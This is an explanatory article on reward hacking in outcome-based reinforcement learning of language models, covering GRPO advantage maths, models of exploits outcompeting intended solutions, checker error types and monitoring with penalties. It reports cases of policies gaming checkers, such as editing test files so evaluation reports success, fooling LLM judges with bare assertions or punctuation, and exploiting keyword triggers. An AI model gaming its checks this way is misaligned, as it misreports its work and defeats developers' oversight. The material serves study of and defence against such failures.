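# When outcome-based training favours exploits over intended solutions

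## How outcome-based training can reward the wrong strategy

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, most widely for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. In outcome-based training, the reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests or an answer matches the key, and not on how the model reached it.

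Scoring only the outcome makes the reward easy to compute, but the scoring can be wrong. When it rewards bad work, training reinforces the behaviour that produced it, just as it would for good work. Researchers call this reward hacking. A scoring flaw can have no effect on a training run or come to dominate it, depending on the model and the task as well as the flaw itself.

### The training loop

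Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" because it amounts to a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lays out the standard formulation, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, a complete response is an episode, and the reward is usually zero until the response ends.

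Each round of training starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The policy generates a group of separate responses, called rollouts, and a checker assigns each one a reward. The checker may be a rule that compares answers, a suite of tests, a second language model, or a person. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An algorithm then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout scored than the average for the same prompt. The update changes the policy's parameters so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable. The updated policy generates the next round of rollouts, so the responses accepted early in training affect which responses are sampled later.

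Even small experiments generate many responses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. That makes 76,800 responses, any of which could contain something that the checker wrongly accepts.

### GRPO and a group of eight

Many of the experiments on this subject use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, relies on a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that model and takes the average of the group as its baseline. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

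A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token of the rollout receives the same advantage, whether it belonged to a clever step, a mistake or padding. The algorithm limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and the original version adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Neither limit depends on whether the response was correct.

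When rewards are binary and a share q of a group of eight rollouts is accepted, the mean reward is q and the sample standard deviation (dividing by seven rather than eight) is √(8q(1−q)/7). An accepted rollout gets an advantage of √(7(1−q)/(8q)), the expression that Lyu and colleagues use, and a rejected one gets −√(7q/(8(1−q))).

| Accepted rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Sample standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
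|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.463 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.535 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.463 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.354 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

If only one of eight rollouts is accepted, its advantage is 2.47. If six are accepted, each has an advantage of 0.54, although the checker gives every accepted rollout the same reward of 1. A success on a prompt where the policy mostly fails therefore moves the policy four to five times as much as a success on one where it mostly succeeds. If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) attributes such groups mainly to tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the policy.

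The *DeepSeekMath* text does not specify which standard deviation the formula uses. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses the population form, which divides by the group size. This raises every figure in the table by about 7 per cent but changes no comparison between groups. Removing the standard deviation altogether has a larger effect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO does this. An accepted rollout then gets 1 − q, so the two cases above become 0.875 and 0.25, and the rare success still counts 3.5 times as much as the common one.

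The formula has no term for how a rollout earned its reward. Suppose a problem is so hard that seven honest attempts fail, and the eighth response makes no real attempt but still passes the checker. It receives the full 2.47, just as a correct solution would have. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

### Exploits and intended solutions

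A false positive is a wrong response that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Measured reward is the reward the checker gives, and true reward is the reward a perfect checker would give. An intended solution earns reward by doing the task as its designer meant it to be done. An exploit is a strategy that the checker rewards even though the strategy doesn't do the task that way.

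In a programming exercise, a checker may run the submitted code against a set of tests. The intended solution is a program that computes the right output for any valid input. If the policy can write to the test files, it can also score by changing the evaluation so that it reports success. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi tabulate, a small model, Phi-4-mini, did this. Its hacking rate reached 99.9 per cent, while it really solved 1.2 per cent of the problems on a single attempt.

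Judges can also reward responses that contain no solution. Lyu and colleagues gave a policy mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and a language model compared each response with a reference answer. The intended solution was to work the problem and give the right number. The exploits included a bare assertion that the answer was correct, a stock opening phrase with no reasoning after it, and a lone punctuation mark. One judge, which its makers had fine-tuned for this kind of grading, accepted the punctuation mark as correct on 63 per cent of 471 test problems.

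Whether a strategy is an exploit or an intended solution depends on what the designer wanted. A right answer based on faulty reasoning counts as correct if the designer cares only about the answer, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning.

### From a flaw to a takeover

People often run together three separate events: a flaw exists, the policy finds it, and the exploit becomes the dominant strategy.

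Whether a checker has a flaw depends only on the checker, so anyone can test for one without training a model, by giving the checker bad responses and counting how many it accepts. A strategy's acceptance rate is the probability that the checker rewards it. A high acceptance rate does not by itself predict that a policy will exploit the flaw during training. Lyu and colleagues describe a result from Huang and colleagues, who trained policies against two related judges. The first judge failed the static tests at high rates but was not exploited during training. The second judge, which was fine-tuned from the first and was more accurate, was exploited.

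Training finds a flaw in the checker only when the policy produces an exploit that the checker accepts. The rate at which the policy produces the exploit before training is its starting propensity. Multiplying that rate by the acceptance rate gives the exposure, which is how often the exploit earns a reward at the start of training. Starting propensities can be tiny. Lyu and colleagues sampled their base policy 174,760 times, and only 19 responses fell into any of the 14 families of exploit they were looking for. When they trained that policy against a judge known to be vulnerable, five of its 76,800 training responses belonged to those families, and no exploit took hold. To see any exploit take over at this scale, they had to plant examples of the exploits in the policy's earlier training data, so their later results describe policies with an artificially raised propensity.

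An exploit outcompetes the intended solution when it becomes the policy's main way of earning reward. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) offer a usable threshold for this, counting hacking as dominant from the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exhibit it. They call that step the onset, but the word is more useful for the earlier step at which an exploit begins a sustained rise, which is how Lyu and colleagues use it. Lyu and colleagues require a gain of five percentage points over the starting rate, sustained for two consecutive evaluations. They also found that the first exploit to rise does not always become dominant. In three of four runs in which they had planted two exploits and the more frequent one rose first, the other had replaced it by step 300.

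### Delay, plateau and collapse

Dominance describes what the policy does, but not what happens to its real ability. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide terms for this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They compare the true reward in a run with a faulty checker to the true reward in the same run with a perfect one.

- Delay: true reward stays below that of the clean run for most of training but eventually reaches a similar level.
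- Plateau: true reward rises, then settles at a level below the one that the clean run attains.
- Collapse: true reward falls during training, in the worst case to the level of random guessing.

Which of these happens depends largely on whether the checker's errors are random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn to trigger. The comparison also requires a checker accurate enough to stand in for the truth, which developers seldom have. Egashira and colleagues used sums of decimal numbers because a short program can grade them exactly. A developer who sees only the measured reward can mistake a plateau or a collapse for success, because that reward can keep rising as the policy gets better at earning it with wrong answers.

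An exploit can become dominant without causing the true reward to collapse. If a checker wrongly rewards a particular opening word, the policy may learn to put that word before otherwise sound reasoning. The exploit then appears in nearly every rollout while the true reward stalls.

### Earlier work on reward hacking

The problem predates language models trained this way. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues included it among the research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In their running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. They traced such failures to six general causes, including Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. They expected the problem to become more common as agents and their environments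 grew more complex, and they warned that an agent that found an easy way to get high reward would not be inclined to stop using it.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed reward functions in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. More capable agents often earned a higher measured reward but a lower true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the model passed a certain size. In the traffic simulation, the flawed reward was based on average speed, but the designers wanted short journeys. Small policies learned to merge cars onto the motorway smoothly. Larger ones stopped the merging cars on the slip road, which kept the average speed high but left their passengers stuck.

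*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave a formal definition the same year. It calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If a policy may take any mixture of actions, two reward functions can meet this condition only when one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives a policy nothing to learn from. By this standard almost every imperfect checker is hackable in principle, so the practical question is when hacking actually occurs.

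Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It considers only stand-in rewards that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the untrained model, a collapse to below the starting level would qualify as hacking, but a plateau somewhat above it would not, even if the model misses most of the improvement that training was meant to deliver.

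### Rewarding steps, and what decides the race

One proposed remedy is to reward the steps of a solution rather than its result. A checker that reads each step could withhold reward from a right answer with faulty working. *DeepSeekMath* gives another reason to reward steps, which is that a single reward at the end may be too little guidance for a complex problem. But step-level checkers are also flawed models, and Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which policies learned to exploit them.

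Roughly, training favours an exploit when the checker accepts it more often than the policy's other responses to the same prompt. Five factors affect whether this happens and how far it goes. The first is how often the policy produces the exploit, since training cannot reinforce a response that never occurs. The second is the difficulty of the real task. When the task is harder, fewer honest rollouts share the reward, so an exploit earns closer to 2.47 than to 0.54. The other three are the share of training environments that contain a usable flaw, the strength of the checker relative to the policy, and the amount of optimization the developer applies.

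## A simple model of the race between exploit and solution

Suppose a policy can respond to a prompt in only two ways. It uses an exploit in a share x of its rollouts, and the checker accepts the exploit at rate a. In the rest, it makes an honest attempt, which earns the reward at rate s. Before training, x is the starting propensity and x times a is the exposure. Real policies have far more than two options, and honest attempts vary considerably, but two options are enough to work out whether training raises or lowers x, and roughly how fast.

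### The growth condition

The average reward over all rollouts is xa + (1 − x)s. The exploit's average advantage, before any rescaling, is its own expected reward minus that average:

a − [xa + (1 − x)s] = (1 − x)(a − s)

The factor 1 − x is positive as long as the policy still makes some honest attempts, so the exploit gains share only if a exceeds s. GRPO divides this advantage by the standard deviation, which changes its size but not its sign.

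Whether training favours an exploit therefore depends on how its acceptance rate compares with the success rate of honest attempts. An exploit that the checker accepts only 5 per cent of the time still spreads if honest attempts succeed 2 per cent of the time, while one accepted 90 per cent of the time becomes less common if honest attempts succeed 95 per cent of the time.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model that divides responses into correct and incorrect ones. In that model, incorrect responses die out whenever the checker accepts correct responses at a higher rate than incorrect ones. The difference between these rates is known as Youden's index. The two results are compatible. In the 5 per cent example, the checker may accept every correct solution and so be far better than chance, but the policy hardly ever produces a correct solution.

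In one run by Lyu and colleagues, the exploit they had predicted would spread had an acceptance rate of 30 per cent, while the judge accepted 26 per cent of the starting policy's responses overall. The exploit's frequency stayed flat. The four-point gap narrowly meets the condition for growth, but growth is proportional to the gap, so it is 20 times slower than with a gap of 80 points.

When there are several exploits, each one becomes more common only if its average reward is higher than the average across everything the policy produces. This explains why the first exploit to spread is sometimes displaced later. Once it makes up most of each group, the average reward approaches its own acceptance rate, and only a strategy that the judge accepts more often can still spread. In the runs where a second exploit spread after the first, Lyu and colleagues found that the judge accepted the second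 more often.

### Two illustrative growth curves

The condition gives the direction of change, but the speed depends on how the training algorithm turns an advantage into a change of share. Two idealized rules give very different speeds. Both treat training as continuous, ignore sampling noise and hold a and s fixed, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts of a training run.

The first rule is replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Each strategy grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Writing x' for the rate of change of x,

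x' = x(1 − x)(a − s)

The odds of the exploit, x/(1 − x), then grow exponentially at rate a − s. If the exploit starts at a share x₀, it reaches half of all rollouts after time ln((1 − x₀)/x₀)/(a − s), which grows only with the logarithm of 1/x₀.

The second rule is plain policy gradient on a two-option softmax. The policy stores a score for each option, u for the exploit and v for the honest attempt, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, so that x = eᵘ/(eᵘ + eᵛ). Each update moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The slope of the average reward is x(1 − x)(a − s) with respect to u and the negative of that with respect to v, so the gap between the scores widens at the rate 2x(1 − x)(a − s). A small change in the gap changes x by x(1 − x) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

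x' = 2x²(1 − x)²(a − s)

The time for the exploit to reach half of all rollouts is now [1/x₀ − 1/(1 − x₀) + 2 ln((1 − x₀)/x₀)] / (2(a − s)). When the exploit starts out rare, 1/x₀ is much larger than the other terms in the brackets.

With a = 1 and s = 0.2, the times to reach half of all rollouts are as follows.

| Starting share | Replicator dynamics | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7 | 67.6 |
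| 0.1% | 8.6 | 633 |

The units are arbitrary because a higher learning rate would shorten every entry, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. When the exploit is ten times rarer, the takeover takes 1.5 times as long under replicator dynamics and 9.4 times as long under policy gradient. Rarity slows policy gradient in two ways. The policy seldom samples a rare option, so the option's score seldom changes, and each change in score changes a small probability only slightly.

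Rad and colleagues derive both forms for GRPO. Their basic version divides the squared terms of the policy-gradient rule by the standard deviation of the rewards. It lacks the factor of 2 because they use a single score. In the example above, the standard deviation starts near 0.4, so dividing by it makes early growth about two and a half times as fast. If each update also penalises moving away from the current policy, small steps give replicator dynamics instead. The onsets measured by Lyu and colleagues look more like the policy-gradient curve, because they came earlier roughly in proportion to exposure. Neither equation accounts for the fact that a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt and response.

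### Racing a policy that is learning the task

So far s has stayed fixed, but the purpose of training is to raise it. A simple way to add this to the replicator version is to let honest skill follow an S-shaped curve:

s' = k(1 − x)s(1 − s)

The constant k sets how fast the policy learns the task compared with how fast the exploit spreads. The factor 1 − x appears because the policy practises the task only when it makes honest attempts. One reason to expect k to be well below 1 is that a single opening phrase or trick with the test files may work on every prompt, whereas the correct answers differ from prompt to prompt. The equation is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has fitted it to data.

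The exploit grows while s is below a and shrinks once s is above it, so it peaks when the two are equal. Dividing one equation by the other gives the exact height of the peak. With a = 0.6 and an initial s of 0.2, the peak is x₀ × 1.465^(1/k). If this exceeds 1, there is no peak. The exploit takes over all the rollouts before s reaches a, so honest attempts run out and skill stops improving.

| Learning speed k | Exploit starts at 1% | Exploit starts at 0.1% |
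|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | peaks at 6.8%, then fades | peaks at 0.7%, then fades |
| 0.1 | peaks at 46%, then fades | peaks at 4.6%, then fades |
| 0.06 | takes over, with s stuck at 37% | peaks at 58%, then fades |
| 0.05 | takes over, with s stuck at 33% | takes over, with s stuck at 47% |

The same flaw in the same checker can therefore cause a temporary problem or end useful training, depending on how common the exploit is at the start. At k = 0.06, a tenfold difference in starting share is enough to change the outcome. A rarer exploit takes longer to spread, and in that time the policy can become good enough at the task that the exploit no longer gives an advantage.

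True reward in this model is (1 − x)s. When the exploit takes over, true reward goes to zero because the policy stops attempting the task, even though its skill never falls. If it were made to attempt the task again, it would succeed more often than it did before training.

An exploit that the checker always accepts is harder to get rid of. The honest success rate can approach a = 1 but can't exceed it, so the exploit's share of rollouts may stop growing but never declines. With k = 0.5, that share climbs from 1 per cent to 25 per cent and stays there.

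### Rare exploits and finite samples

In the equations, a very rare exploit grows by tiny, steady amounts. But a real training run samples a limited number of responses, so the exploit appears only occasionally and at irregular intervals. At a share of 0.01 per cent and the 256 rollouts a step that Lyu and colleagues used, it appears about once in 39 steps on average, and a stretch of 100 steps has about an 8 per cent chance of containing no example. If the checker accepts only one example in 20, the first reward takes nearly 800 steps on average, longer than many experiments on this subject last.

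A rewarded exploit receives the full advantage of 2.47 only if the other seven rollouts in its group all fail. When honest attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time, this happens in about 21 per cent of cases.

Rad and colleagues compare this randomness to genetic drift, the process by which chance changes the frequency of a gene in a small population. The fluctuations around the smooth curve shrink with the square root of the number of rollouts per group, so quadrupling the group size halves them. Chance matters most when the exploit is rare. Two early sightings of the exploit close together can start a takeover that would happen much later, or not at all, in another run with the same settings. In steps without a sighting, the model learns only from honest attempts, which gives s a head start that the smooth equations understate.

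### What formal theory says about amplification

Several of these results have counterparts in published proofs. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed an idealized GRPO with binary rewards, no limit on the size of an update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is also the starting policy. Each round multiplies the probability of every accepted response by one common factor and that of every rejected response by another, smaller one. If p is the probability of acceptance on a prompt in one round and p₀ is the starting value, the next round's value is

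1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−1/(β√(p(1 − p)))))

where β is the strength of the penalty. (The full formula adds a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) Any value at which this process settles is higher than p₀. With β = 1 and p₀ = 20 per cent, for example, acceptance jumps to about 75 per cent in the first round and settles near 68 per cent. In a test on school-level mathematics problems, Mroueh found that a small model's average success rate rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent, while problems with an initial success rate of zero barely moved.

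The proof uses only the fact that the reward is 0 or 1, so "success" here means acceptance. If the probability of every accepted response grows by the same factor, the ratio of exploits to correct solutions among them stays the same. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states this as a formal baseline. When training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and staying close to the starting model, the odds of an accepted wrong answer against a correct one are the same as before training. For example, if 1 in 20 accepted responses was an exploit at the start, 1 in 20 still is at the end.

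This seems to contradict the growth curves, in which an exploit with a = 1 takes over completely. The results differ because the growth curves held s fixed, as if training could never make a correct answer more likely within honest attempts, whereas the baseline assumes that training raises the probability of a correct answer as easily as that of an exploit, which corresponds roughly to k = 1. Actual training falls somewhere between the two, and theory has to explain why it departs from the baseline.

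In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi wrote that the field's largest gap was the lack of such a theory for exploitable errors under group-relative updates. Two papers from the same autumn fill part of that gap. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study plain gradient ascent on the checker's reward, without GRPO's normalization. They track q, the share of accepted responses that are exploits, and identify two effects that change it.

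- Hack bias is never negative and, other things equal, grows with q. The more of the reward comes from exploits, the more each update favours them.
- Leakage comes from generalization. If whatever distinguishes correct responses from rejected ones is even more typical of exploits (a confident final statement, say), then learning from correct solutions also spreads exploits. Leakage can have the opposite sign too, and if it is strong enough it reverses the growth.

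The exploit share grows when the sum of the two is positive. Total acceptance is rising as well, so true reward falls only when the loss from the shift towards exploits outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. In a small simulated task, Moya and colleagues started with exploits making up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of accepted responses. Correctness rose along with reward in the 10 per cent case, rose and then declined in the 30 per cent case, and declined throughout in the 50 per cent case.

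Li and colleagues focus on the parameters that prompts share. Training on a prompt makes a particular wrong answer more likely on all prompts if the checker accepts it there, and less likely if the checker rejects it. To a first approximation, the answer spreads if the share of prompts on which the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate, weighting each prompt by how often the policy gives the answer there and how strongly the prompt affects the others. This is the growth condition with *a* averaged over prompts. Because the pass rate rises during training, the same wrong answer can spread early and become less common later.

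They tested this on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The task was 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13 per cent of rewarded responses were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5 per cent when each wrong answer worked on a single problem and 16 per cent when one wrong answer worked on all 64. When each problem had its own parameters, sharing a wrong answer no longer had this effect.

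The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. The ten runs behind the 16 per cent ranged from 2 to 56 per cent, and their median was slightly below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer spread in all ten runs. Li and colleagues caution that their threshold rests on simplifying assumptions that don't hold for their own models, and that it doesn't predict where suppression turns into growth. Their main experiments subtract the average reward, as GRPO does, but don't divide by the standard deviation. They found the same trend with ordinary sampled GRPO, but no proof yet covers the full algorithm.

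### Penalties for being caught

A developer can also lower the exploit's payoff. Suppose a monitor catches an exploit with probability d, and a caught exploit loses its reward and pays a penalty c. Its effective payoff is a(1 − d) − cd, and it stops growing once

d > (a − s)/(a + c)

With a = 1 and s = 0.2, a monitor that only withholds the reward has to catch 80 per cent of exploits. A penalty of 1 lowers the requirement to 40 per cent, and a penalty of 3 lowers it to 20 per cent. The monitor has to catch a larger share on harder tasks, because honest attempts earn less reward on average. The formula assumes that the monitor never flags an honest attempt by mistake. False alarms would reduce the average reward for honest attempts, especially when the penalty is large. If the policy also has a version of the exploit that the monitor misses, that version keeps its full reward and competes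 separately with the intended solution.

A monitor needs information that the checker lacks. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably detect exploits from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, response, verdict and gradient. This is because the record would be the same if all the accepted responses were correct. A developer who knows that a lone punctuation mark can't be a solution, for example, is using outside information.

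Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted responses for true correctness and adding a correction to each update to counteract the exploits found. They prove that the exploit share falls only while the correction is stronger than hack bias and leakage combined, so a weak correction slows the exploit's growth without stopping it. A plain correction can suppress correct solutions that resemble the exploits, and in one simulation it initially reduced both. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast total acceptance rises, so that any probability taken from exploits goes to correct responses.

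They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Under ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 per cent were correct when every accepted response could be audited, and 95.2 per cent when a quarter could. The policy had learned exploits and correct solutions in equal measure before this training began, so there were many examples of both to audit from the first round, whereas there would be far fewer examples of an exploit that appears once in 39 steps.

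## Which checker errors a policy can learn to use

The growth condition depends on how often the checker accepts one particular strategy. Published error rates usually measure something broader, such as the share of all wrong responses that a checker accepts. Two checkers with the same overall rate can affect training very differently. If one accepts a random 10 per cent of wrong answers, the policy can do nothing to raise that share. Another might accept every wrong answer that opens with a certain phrase, which 10 per cent of the policy's wrong answers do. The policy can then learn to open all its answers that way.

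Egashira and colleagues call an error random if it depends only on whether the response is correct. Its rate stays constant during training. They call an error systematic if it depends on the content, such as a keyword, a format or a particular question, so its rate can rise or fall as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Some systematic errors have no such trigger. For example, if an answer key is wrong about one question, changing the style of a response won't make the checker accept wrong answers to other questions.

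### Random errors and Youden's index

Let c be the share of responses that are truly correct, f the false-positive rate and n the false-negative rate. A correct response earns the reward with probability 1 − n and a wrong one with probability f, so the expected reward is

c(1 − n) + (1 − c)f = f + Jc, where J = 1 − f − n

J is Youden's index, which the previous section introduced. Subtracting the expected reward gives the average advantage of each type of response before any rescaling:

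- correct: (1 − n) − (f + Jc) = J(1 − c)
- wrong: f − (f + Jc) = −Jc

Random checker errors multiply the advantages of both correct and wrong responses by J, which is 1 minus the fraction of wrong responses accepted minus the fraction of correct responses rejected. J is 1 for a perfect checker. If the checker accepts 20 per cent of wrong responses and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones, J is 0.7 and the policy gets 70 per cent of the push towards correct responses that a perfect checker would give.

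Rad and colleagues derive three regimes from this. When J is positive, the policy eventually reaches the same endpoint as it would with a perfect checker, but noise slows training, which takes roughly twice as long at J = 0.5. When J is zero, the checker is as likely to accept a wrong response as a correct one, and the policy drifts at random. When J is negative, wrong responses become more common until accuracy reaches zero.

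The experiments used Python programming problems and Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems before training. The submitted programs were run against unit tests, and the verdicts were flipped at random, with a different pair of error rates in each setting. Each figure below is an average over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
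|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. Even a slightly negative J destroyed almost all of the model's ability, although part of that loss may have another cause. The training software gave zero reward to responses that exceeded the length limit, which Rad and colleagues suspect lowered J further as the policy got worse. Every noisy run was still behind clean training when training stopped, so the runs do not show that noisy and clean training reach the same final performance.

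The two settings with J = 0.3 also differ, because false positives do more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to their convergence rates, but those rates describe a policy that is already almost perfect, and they imply faster convergence with the checker without false negatives, which did worse. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likelier explanation. At the starting accuracy, the checker with only false negatives accepts about 4 per cent of responses, and the one with only false positives about 74 per cent. GRPO gives rare rewards larger advantages, so in groups of eight the average push towards correct responses is about 25 per cent stronger with the false-negative checker.

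### How much random noise a policy tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained language models on mathematics while inverting the reward for a random share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that when 40 per cent of questions had inverted rewards, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. J averaged only 0.2 across the questions in that run. With no inverted rewards, the model reached 75.85 per cent. With 50 per cent inverted, where the average J is zero, it didn't learn.

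On an inverted question, the checker rewards all wrong answers and no correct ones, so J is −1. The policy still improved, presumably because sound reasoning transfers between questions more readily than assorted mistakes do.

J does not explain why models differ. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 30 per cent of questions, an average J of 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly found that Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels corrupted, but Llama deteriorated on the same subjects from 50 per cent, as did Qwen on graph problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such differences to how well the model handles the type of task before training.

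One result contradicts the theory. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, for which J is zero, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), such gains don't transfer to the Llama and OLMo model families. Qwen may have seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. They regard the cause of the gains as unsettled, since other researchers attribute them to the way the algorithm limits updates or to the model's general strength. Tolerance of noise measured with Qwen on this test is therefore weak evidence of how another model would respond.

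### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic checker errors on the same task. The problems were sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and a program generated new ones at every step. They trained two base models (models without instruction tuning), Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four rollouts per problem, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward.

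They planted one error at a time in an otherwise perfect checker:

- Random errors flipped the verdict on 20 or 50 per cent of wrong responses, or of correct ones.
- Format errors rejected correct answers that contained a certain mathematical formatting mark, or those that lacked it.
- Tolerance errors accepted wrong answers within 10 per cent of the right one, or within 100 per cent.
- Keyword errors accepted any response that contained a chosen word, either "Certainly" or "python".

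The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each model solved on a single attempt.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None (perfect checker) | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts 20% of wrong responses | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects 20% of correct responses | 85.3% | 89.2% |
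| Random: rejects 50% of correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random checker errors and systematic false negatives usually lowered performance by a few points. Performance plateaued with tolerance errors and with errors tied to the word "Certainly", while errors tied to the word "python" left both models performing far worse than before training.

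Under the tolerance errors, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 per cent by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the reward, so the policy had no differences in reward within a group to learn from, and it stopped improving. With the "Certainly" error, the policy put the word at the start and mostly still did the sum properly. With the "python" error, it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. It could not run code, so the number was arbitrary.

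A developer relying on J measured before training would have misjudged these checkers. The "python" checker made very few errors on the untrained models' responses, so J started close to 1, yet both models collapsed. In another test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which put J close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that made the language-identification program misclassify its answers. Both models then learned arithmetic, although more slowly.

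The broad pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. It changed with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" during training and so learned as if the checker had no flaw. The same model collapsed under most of the tolerance errors, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers and had little to gain from becoming exact. So whether a policy can exploit an error, and how much harm the error does, depends on the policy as well as the checker.

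### Why one pattern stalls learning and another destroys it

To explain the two keywords, Egashira and colleagues define a pattern's conditional advantage. They sample responses, compute each one's advantage with the perfect checker, and average over the responses that contain the pattern t:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*ᵢ, summed over the responses i in Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the set of responses containing t, and A*ᵢ is the true advantage of response i. For example, in a group of four with two correct responses, each correct response has an advantage of about +0.87 and each wrong response about −0.87. A phrase that appears in both correct responses and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of 0.87/3, or about 0.29.

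The measure shows what else training reinforces along with the pattern. This is good reasoning if responses with the pattern tend to be correct, and the habits behind their mistakes if they tend to be wrong. Starting frequency matters because a common pattern earns the undeserved reward from the first step, before the policy has learned to do without the pattern.

They tested this by training OLMo against many three-token trigger phrases. They found 149 suitable phrases in 10,240 responses by the untrained model, each appearing in 5 to 15 per cent of them. They trained one model per phrase for all 30 phrases with positive conditional advantage and a random quarter of the 119 with negative conditional advantage. Four of the runs show the pattern.

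| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
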